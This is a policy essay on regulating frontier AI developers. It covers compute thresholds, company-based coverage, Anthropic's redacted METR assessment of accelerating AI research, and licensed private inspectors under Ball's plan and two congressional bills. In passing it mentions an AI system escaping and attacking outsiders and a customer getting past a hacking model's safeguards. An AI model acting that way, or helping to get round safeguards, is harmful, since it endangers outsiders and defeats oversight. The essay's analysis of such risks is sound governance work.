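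Aviation offers a better model. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which can't fine them or take away their licences. The aviation regulator generally agrees not to use these reports to punish pilots, who have sent in more than a million. California partly separates reporting from enforcement, since its emergency office receives incident reports and the attorney general brings the lawsuits. A federal law could go further and forbid the agency that receives reports from sharing them for any other purpose without a court order. The law would need an exception for immediate danger, which officials would be tempted to stretch.

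### Why thresholds decay

A fixed computing threshold gradually covers companies that legislators meant to leave out. Suppose a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations then takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs $56 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same training run costs $14 million after four years and $7 million after six. By then a medium-sized company could exceed the threshold while building an ordinary product.

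Models that legislators meant to include also fall below the reporting threshold. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a dangerous model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. An equivalent model trained in the third year would be just as dangerous but exempt.

A training threshold doesn't count the computation a system's owner spends on each answer, and since OpenAI released its o1 model, some of a system's ability has depended on that computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1 came out around the time of the SB 1047 veto. Many people had expected a much larger model, but OpenAI had instead trained o1 to reason before answering, and it did better the longer it had to think. Its small version,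 o1-mini, almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train but beat many leading models at coding.

SB 1047 also had a cost threshold of $100 million, which legislators added to reassure small companies. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. It had spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model, although that figure leaves out earlier experiments. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have needed to pass a new bill to correct the threshold.

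Ball had doubted compute thresholds since at least March 2024. In Hyperdimensional he described how the Japanese company Sakana AI had found a way to combine existing models into a better one, using far less computation than training a new model. He concluded that the thresholds were "of limited use for policymakers".

Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers use one model to write training data for another, and a law has to specify whether that work counts. When a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, the law also has to specify whether the repeated part counts. If a model learns continuously after release, every use of it might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but that different states may answer them differently. Companies would then have a reason to arrange their work to stay just under the threshold, and officials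 would have a reason to inspect their methods.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition regularly. They admit that this gives unelected officials power over an important technology, and suggest keeping the delegated authority narrow. A classical liberal might prefer the compromise in California's SB 53, which keeps the definition in the statute but requires a state department to recommend changes to the legislature every year. Updating the definition this way is slower than through an agency rule, but elected legislators remain responsible for deciding who must report.

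Congress could also write the adjustment into the law. For example, the threshold could rise each year to a tenth of the largest training run any company had reported. Anyone could calculate the figure, and no official could change it to favour a friend. But the threshold would track only the growth of computation, and would still miss a small model with dangerous abilities.

### Regulating companies instead of models

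Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law's coverage on the company rather than the model. In their example, the law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year or plans to do so this year. They expect this to cover five to ten American companies. Accountants already know how to measure spending, and the list of top companies changes more slowly than their technology does.

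Some writers compare AI companies to banks. American regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't change after approval. A bank's product can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, which is why much of banking law applies to the whole bank rather than its individual products. Similarly, some dangers at an AI company don't come from a particular model. A spy might steal the company's research methods, or an employee might sabotage its security systems. A company might also own one model that acts skilfully on its own and a weaker one that knows about biological weapons, and the danger might come from connecting them.

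Regulating companies instead of individual models also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. Winter and Bullock note that in Europe it's often unclear whether changing a model creates a new one with its own legal duties. If the duties applied to the company, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was building, whether or not that counted as a new model, and report important decisions in between.

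A company could try to avoid the duty to report by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such tricks would be obvious among so few developers. They worry more that cheap models well behind the leaders could help somebody make a biological weapon. They have no good answer to that, and warn that restricting who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty.

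California's $500 million revenue test moves partway towards this approach, but revenue is a poor substitute for spending. A spending test would cover a laboratory with billions from investors and no products, which could otherwise train the most powerful model in the world and escape the main duties.

The company approach requires less knowledge of officials, who need a company's accounts and not a theory of which models are dangerous. It deals less well with the problem of power. Ball has warned that regulators grow close to the companies they deal with, and a law covering five to ten companies would keep them in contact for years. Hayek accepted special rules for a class of people if those inside and outside the class could both recognise them as justified. Big developers might accept regular reporting on those terms, especially since some have asked for federal rules. They would be less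 likely to accept operating licences and constant inspection like those for nuclear power plants, the most intensive form of regulation mentioned by Ball and Ramakrishnan. Their proposal leaves open which duties companies should have, so it can't by itself reassure anyone who fears that reporting will grow into licensing.

### What Anthropic showed METR

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from disclosure. Anthropic gave the evaluators data on its training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. They used this information to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's commentary on the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives the range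 as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Outsiders couldn't have worked this out from released models alone. Mowshowitz points out that the public models are consistent with one sudden jump and no lasting change in pace, but not once the internal models are included. A law that requires information only when a company releases a model would therefore miss much of what matters.

The assessment also revealed a gap between what Anthropic published and what it wrote privately. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but "about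 two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's agreement with METR let it remove any non-public information before publication. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but can't judge how good it is. METR adds that much of it was open to more than one interpretation. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of what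 might slow progress down, which people who fear runaway AI would especially want to read.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the missing pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them would help every rival go faster, including less careful ones, which would harm outsiders as well as the company. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and nobody outside the company can tell which purpose explains a given deletion.

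The state laws wouldn't have produced this evidence. SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic risks, and its definition of those risks doesn't clearly cover how fast a company's research is speeding up. Opponents of compulsory reporting can fairly say that the most revealing disclosure of the year was voluntary, though supporters can answer that Anthropic decided how much to disclose.

On November 27 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment, and on December 4 the company refused. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter from Anthropic's head for Britain and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chairman, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that some material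 should stay unpublished, but asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. Congress already has that power, so it would need no new agency or reporting threshold. But a subpoena to Anthropic alone would single out a company that had let outside evaluators in, and its rivals would learn to keep evaluators out. A duty on every large developer to report the same information in confidence would be more coercive overall, but it would treat the companies alike and remove the advantage of saying nothing.

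## Can private inspectors stand between the state and the labs?

When METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026, Anthropic decided what the evaluators could publish, and their findings had no legal consequences. Ball's 2025 paper on private governance proposes inspectors with more power. Government would authorise several competing private bodies to check frontier developers, and would protect the developers that pass from some lawsuits. Ball hopes this will give the state a real but narrow role in AI safety while keeping officials away from individual models.

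### How the plan would work

A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies, each of which writes its own safety and security standards and checks whether AI developers meet them. To get a licence, a body must show technical and legal competence and independence from the AI industry. The commission can license as many bodies as it likes, and Ball thinks it should license several.

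A developer can apply to any of these bodies or to none. If it applies, the body tests it against the published standards and audits it once a year. A developer that passes gains a safe harbour, which protects it from lawsuits over harm that users do with its models. If a criminal uses a certified developer's model to rob a bank, the bank can sue the criminal but not the developer.

A developer loses the protection by behaving recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own operations, so a company could still be sued if its experimental system escaped and attacked outsiders. In one variant, full protection would stop at a set amount of damage, such as $500 million. Above that, a court would either treat the developer like any other defendant or presume that it took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

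The private body can withdraw a developer's protection if the developer breaks the standards. The commission can withdraw the body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring violations. Every developer the body had certified would then lose its protection at once.

Ball justifies the safe harbour by comparing AI to the telephone network. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, although a power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire. He also imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and he thinks nobody would sell the water if the seller were liable for everything the drinkers ever did. The telephone comparison is persuasive for an ordinary chatbot but weaker for a model like Mythos, because a telephone only carries a criminal's words, whereas a hacking model can supply a skill the criminal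 lacks.

### One developer, from certificate to revocation

An imaginary developer called Larkspur is worth $20 billion and sells a model with strong hacking skills. Its lawyers estimate a 1% chance each year that a customer's misuse will lead to a successful $2 billion claim, an expected cost of $20 million a year. Joining a licensed body called Beacon would remove that expected cost but require $12 million a year in fees and extra precautions. Larkspur joins because doing so saves it $8 million a year on average.

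Beacon's standards require Larkspur to check who gets the hacking functions, monitor them for suspicious use, and block attempts to get around its safeguards. Beacon's staff test all this for two months and issue a certificate in March. In June a customer gets past the safeguards and steals $300 million from a pension fund. The fund sues Larkspur, and a judge dismisses the case because Larkspur was certified and had not been reckless.

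At the next audit, Beacon discovers that Larkspur has since switched off monitoring for its ten largest customers to save money. It gives the company 60 days to restore the monitoring. Larkspur restores it for only six of the customers, so Beacon withdraws the certificate. Larkspur may go on selling its model, because the certificate is not a licence, but victims of any later misuse can sue. Larkspur's insurer raises its premium, and some banks that relied on the certificate cancel their contracts. Larkspur can fix the problem or try to persuade another body to accept it.

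If Beacon had instead noticed the missing monitoring and kept quiet, the commission could revoke its licence after a serious attack. Larkspur would then lose its protection, and so would a careful rival that also used Beacon. Ball intends this, because it gives every developer a reason to avoid an inspector known to be lax.

The pension fund has a good complaint, because it never agreed to bear the risk of Larkspur's business, yet it pays for the theft. The plan can still leave outsiders better off as a group if inspection prevents enough harm. Suppose misuse costs outsiders $100 million a year and courts make developers repay $20 million of it, so outsiders bear $80 million. If inspections cut misuse by half, outsiders bear $50 million even though developers repay nothing. If inspections cut misuse by only a tenth, outsiders bear $90 million, which is more than they would bear with the courts.

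The developers that lawsuits deter least also have the least reason to accept inspection under this plan. A start-up worth $100 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss from the same 1% risk is at most $1 million a year, and it would not spend $12 million to avoid it.

### Process instead of goals

Ball borrows Hayek's distinction between an order built around a process and one built around a goal. The US Constitution, for example, sets out how people should settle disputes but doesn't say what the country should achieve. An office that licenses models has to know what a safe model looks like, while Ball's commission only has to judge whether an applicant is competent to find out. In an earlier essay in Hyperdimensional, he argued that government should generally not be used to pursue "objectives we cannot define", and he thinks nobody can yet define safety or reliability for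 AI.

Different private inspectors could try different methods. One might hire teams of hackers, another might use AI agents to monitor a developer's systems all day, and a third might specialise in models that anyone can download. Ball asks why people who distrust monopolies almost everywhere else accept one in regulation. A developer can leave a private inspector whose rules have become pointless, but not a government agency. The state's power to imprison people is also a good reason to make it move slowly and predictably. Private inspectors lack that power, so they can change their rules quickly.

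The plan also limits officials directly. The commission would include the heads of several agencies and members chosen by Congress and the president. It would have no broad power to make rules and could judge applicants only on their technical ability. Professions that feared competition from AI would have no single powerful regulator to lobby. Developers could share safety information through a neutral body, with less fear of an antitrust case or of a regulator using the information against them.

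When buyers suffer from their own bad purchases, competition teaches people what works. But developers buy inspection, and strangers suffer if it is poor. Left alone, competition would therefore tend to lead developers to the cheapest inspection that keeps the protection in place. Ball relies on the threat of revocation to correct this, and suggests that legislators could later judge each inspection body by the number of harmful incidents among its clients.

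Counting incidents works for common harms, such as fraud, but not for rare disasters. Suppose a lax inspector's clients have a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a strict inspector's clients have a 0.2% chance. Over five years, the lax inspector's clients have a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster and the strict inspector's clients have a 99% chance. The commission would most likely see two clean records and could not tell from them which inspector was strict.

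### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Ball's plan draws heavily on the work of the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they propose that government set the outcomes and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. An outcome might be a number, such as how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent payments, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. The regulators compete for customers, and companies must buy from one of them. A regulator for banks might build software that continually samples each bank's transactions, a tool that Hadfield and Clark doubt any government would develop.

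The proposed scheme is compulsory and leaves the goals to government because it is meant to address two perceived problems. Legislators can't turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough. But if industry writes the requirements, private people whom voters can't remove decide how much safety to give up for faster progress.

Ball avoids much of this difficulty by confining his inspectors to physical injury and damage to property, which nearly everyone wants to prevent. But people who agree that theft and death are bad still disagree about how much risk to accept for a useful product. Under Ball's plan, each private body sets its own standards for acceptable risk, and developers choose among these standards. A classical liberal can accept this for risks that customers take on themselves, but less easily for risks to outsiders. Hadfield and Clark's version handles risks to outsiders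 better, although it gives government more power and takes away the developer's right to refuse.

### What a deep audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the inspector's job. Its more than forty contributors include both Ball and Gabriel Weil, who disagree about lawsuits against developers. Not every contributor endorsed every claim. Under the proposal, auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including records of how a company trains its models and divides its computing power. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

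Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors mostly rely on information the company supplies. The group recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier developers generally, and says the most advanced developers should soon reach the second, where auditors see more confidential material and depend less on the company's word. Only at the fourth level could auditors rule out serious deception, and neither the third nor the fourth is yet feasible. So an inspector licensed today could catch a careless developer but might miss one determined to lie.

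Another difficulty is that developers update their models almost weekly, as Ball notes, so a certificate from an annual audit would soon describe a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire automatically when the facts behind them change. They would combine regular deep audits with extra reviews after major releases or accidents, and with software that monitors the company continuously. This would make audits more accurate, but it would also put the inspector inside the company permanently, which is much more intrusive than a yearly visit.

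### The credit-rating precedent

In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout acknowledges that verification seems to push companies in simulations to address real problems instead of acting defensively. But he warns that inspectors paid by the companies they inspect may relax their standards to keep those clients, as credit-rating agencies did.

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the bond's seller usually chooses and pays the agency. From 1975, American financial rules relied on ratings from a few agencies that the government had recognised, so sellers needed a good rating whether or not investors trusted it. Agencies gave their highest grade to large numbers of bonds backed by risky mortgages. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that grade in 2006. Under Ball's plan, the developer also chooses and pays its inspector,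 and receives something of legal value in return.

The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. An inspector with two large clients would lose half its income if one left, and its staff would know it. Competition among inspectors is supposed to keep regulation efficient, but it also lets a developer switch inspectors after a harsh report.

There is good evidence that the right rules can keep inspectors honest even when the inspected companies pay. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported that plants over the legal limit met it. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the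 limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The same remedy would improve AI inspection, but it would remove the developer's freedom to choose an inspector, which Ball's market depends on. Inspectors would compete to get and keep a licence instead of competing for customers. Better inspection may justify that loss. A milder rule could let a developer choose its inspector but require it to keep the same one for several years, so that it could not leave after a bad report.

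Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has supervised American accounting firms since the Enron scandal of 2001. In that scandal, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved misleading accounts. Inspectors could also be required to deposit money that victims could claim if an inspector issued a certificate carelessly, so that inspectors would risk losing more than future fees.

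Ball's safeguard is the threat to revoke a body's licence and expose all its clients. He calls it a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it, leaving only four large accounting firms. Three years later, prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared leaving only three. If one of three inspectors certified most of the leading AI developers, the commission would have the same reason not to revoke its licence, and the developers would know it.

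### Does the state come back in?

Stout's main objection is that inspectors would depend on the state for their power. They need licences, access to confidential systems, authority to compel disclosure, and the ability to suspend a certificate. He therefore thinks the plan reorganises government oversight "around a new set of intermediaries" rather than replacing it.

Ball could accept most of that description, since he calls the plan a hybrid. The important question is whether the reorganisation makes it harder for officials to punish a particular developer. Under his plan, an official who disliked Anthropic would have to find fault with its inspector, persuade the rest of a commission, and accept that the inspector's other clients would suffer too. Even then, Anthropic would lose only a legal protection and could keep selling its models. That is a much weaker means of punishment than the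 Commerce Department's letter of June 2026. But the plan would not repeal the powers behind that letter, so officials could bypass the inspectors.

Stout thinks the danger lies in particular abilities, so he also thinks the inspectors would look in the wrong place, and he would prefer clear rules against specific kinds of misuse. His criticism is fair, since the scheme's main reward concerns misuse by customers, but it doesn't account for the accidents of 2026, which no customer caused.

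Leicht's *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* supports the general idea but doubts that it would hold in the most dangerous cases. A developer that believes it is about to transform the world won't care much about later lawsuits, so it could leave the scheme before its most important release. Government would therefore need its own experts for such an emergency. But if private bodies handle the everyday work, politicians may see little reason to pay for those experts, and the state's ability to step in could weaken.

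Leicht also worries about what happens when government treats AI as a matter of national security. Officials might exempt favoured developers on the ground that private inspectors can't keep secrets, leaving stricter rules for everyone else. Or they might require every inspector to meet expensive security standards, which would keep new inspectors out and let government decide who could compete. The June 2026 order has since supported his concern, because it relies on a classified test of hacking ability that a private body could run only if government cleared its staff.

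Defence contractors do handle secrets, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. This makes private inspection of such models possible, but Leicht's point about competition still holds, because few organisations could afford to qualify.

Leicht's remaining objection is to the bargain itself. Ball describes lawsuits as a kind of lottery that could cripple the industry, yet uses the threat of them to make developers join. Leicht calls this quasi-coercive and points out that it gives legislators a reason never to fix the liability system, since a fairer one would make the certificate less valuable. This should trouble a strict libertarian, but a classical liberal who thinks developers ought to pay for harm they carelessly enable has less reason to worry, because on that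 view the threat is just ordinary law.

### Too few inspectors, and home-made standards

An inspector has to understand frontier models well enough to notice what a developer has missed, and most people with that expertise work for developers. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the auditing profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. Ball suggests that inspectors' staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies, and that the law might cap the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Each rule would make inspectors more independent but make it harder for them to recruit.

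The shortage matters less if the law covers only a few companies, and inspectors can subcontract specialised work. AI may also do some of the checking, as Ball expects. But an inspector that relies on a developer's own model to examine that developer would need another way to verify the model's findings.

Even a thorough inspection can achieve little if the developer wrote the standard. A company that promises only to "consider" certain risks will pass an audit of its promises. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and compare a company with the best practice in its industry, as well as with its published policy. This gives private inspectors discretion, so they need to publish their reasons and give developers a way to correct factual errors.

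### The Great American AI Act

Congress is considering a compulsory version of private inspection. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

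The draft covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, each would have to publish a safety plan and hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the plan was good enough and whether the developer followed it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license the inspectors.

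Unlike Ball's bargain, this version gives developers no safe harbour, and victims can still sue them. It protects the inspectors instead, so that nobody could sue them over losses from a model they had audited. Without this protection, a small inspector might refuse to audit a model that could cause a $5 trillion disaster. But an inspector that the developer pays and no victim can sue has less reason to be strict. Its only remaining reason would be the fear of losing its licence.

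*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar any government from using information that companies share with the center to regulate those companies, a safeguard that classical liberals should like. But it would also let the center refer problems found in audits to the attorney general, so a developer would want to know which rule prevailed before speaking freely.

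In July, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes as part of the same framework. The act's duties grow with a company's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would need a yearly audit. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed inspector with access to its records at any time.

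| | Must developers take part? | Who sets the standard? | Who licenses the inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | No | Each private body | A commission with several members |
| Hadfield and Clark's markets | Yes | Government sets outcomes | Government |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | The developer, subject to the inspector's judgement | A center in the Commerce Department |
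| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for the largest | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | An under secretary of commerce |

Both congressional versions would put licensing in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter to Anthropic, under an official whom the commerce secretary appoints. Ball's commission would spread that power more widely, so a classical liberal who supports inspection should want Congress to restore the commission.

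The FRONTIER Act would make inspectors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An inspector who expected a model to bring $500 billion in benefits could therefore accept a 1% chance of a disaster costing $40 trillion, because the expected loss would be only $400 billion. Customers and shareholders would get most of the benefits, while much of the loss would fall on people who had not agreed to the risk. Mill and Nozick would both have asked who bears the risk, which this test does not consider.

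An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. This confirms Stout's suspicion that private inspectors would end up watching the labs for the state. But the bill also limits the secretary's power. A first order would expire after 45 days, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process. Such a rule might have prevented the June letter, although officials could still have cited a different danger, such as foreign espionage.

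LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Like other pending bills, it will lapse in January. A safety group had already told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers doubted the draft would pass, partly because some in the industry opposed it.

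### Federal pre-emption and the state laws

Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws specifically about developing AI models, but not laws about their use, general laws or the ordinary right to sue. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

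The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors aim it at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would preserve laws of general application, though the official summary doesn't explicitly mention the ordinary right to sue. The June summary did, as Weil would want.

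Classical liberals have reasons to support or oppose a national inspection scheme. The case for a single reporting standard applies equally to inspection, but if a national scheme is captured, nobody can escape it by moving to another state. The three-year limit in the June draft sensibly addressed Ball's fear of locking in a mistake, and it would suit the FRONTIER Act too.

Three states have already laid the groundwork for third-party audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, which compares the new auditors to accounting firms. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Newsom signed two California laws on September 9, 2026, which his office called the first American standards for independent AI audits. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating verification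 organisations, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) treats the two bills as halves of the same framework.

The first of these laws is close to Ball's idea. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reports that it is voluntary and that Fathom, the non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored it. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing rules before national and international standards were ready. The federal override might leave both laws in force, because one is voluntary and the other regulates auditors, not developers.

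Classical liberals should be more suspicious of the registry than they have been. It must exist by January 1, 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out audits that state law requires. Registration helps customers identify fraudulent auditors, but if its conditions become demanding, it could also keep out the new inspectors that Ball's competition depends on.
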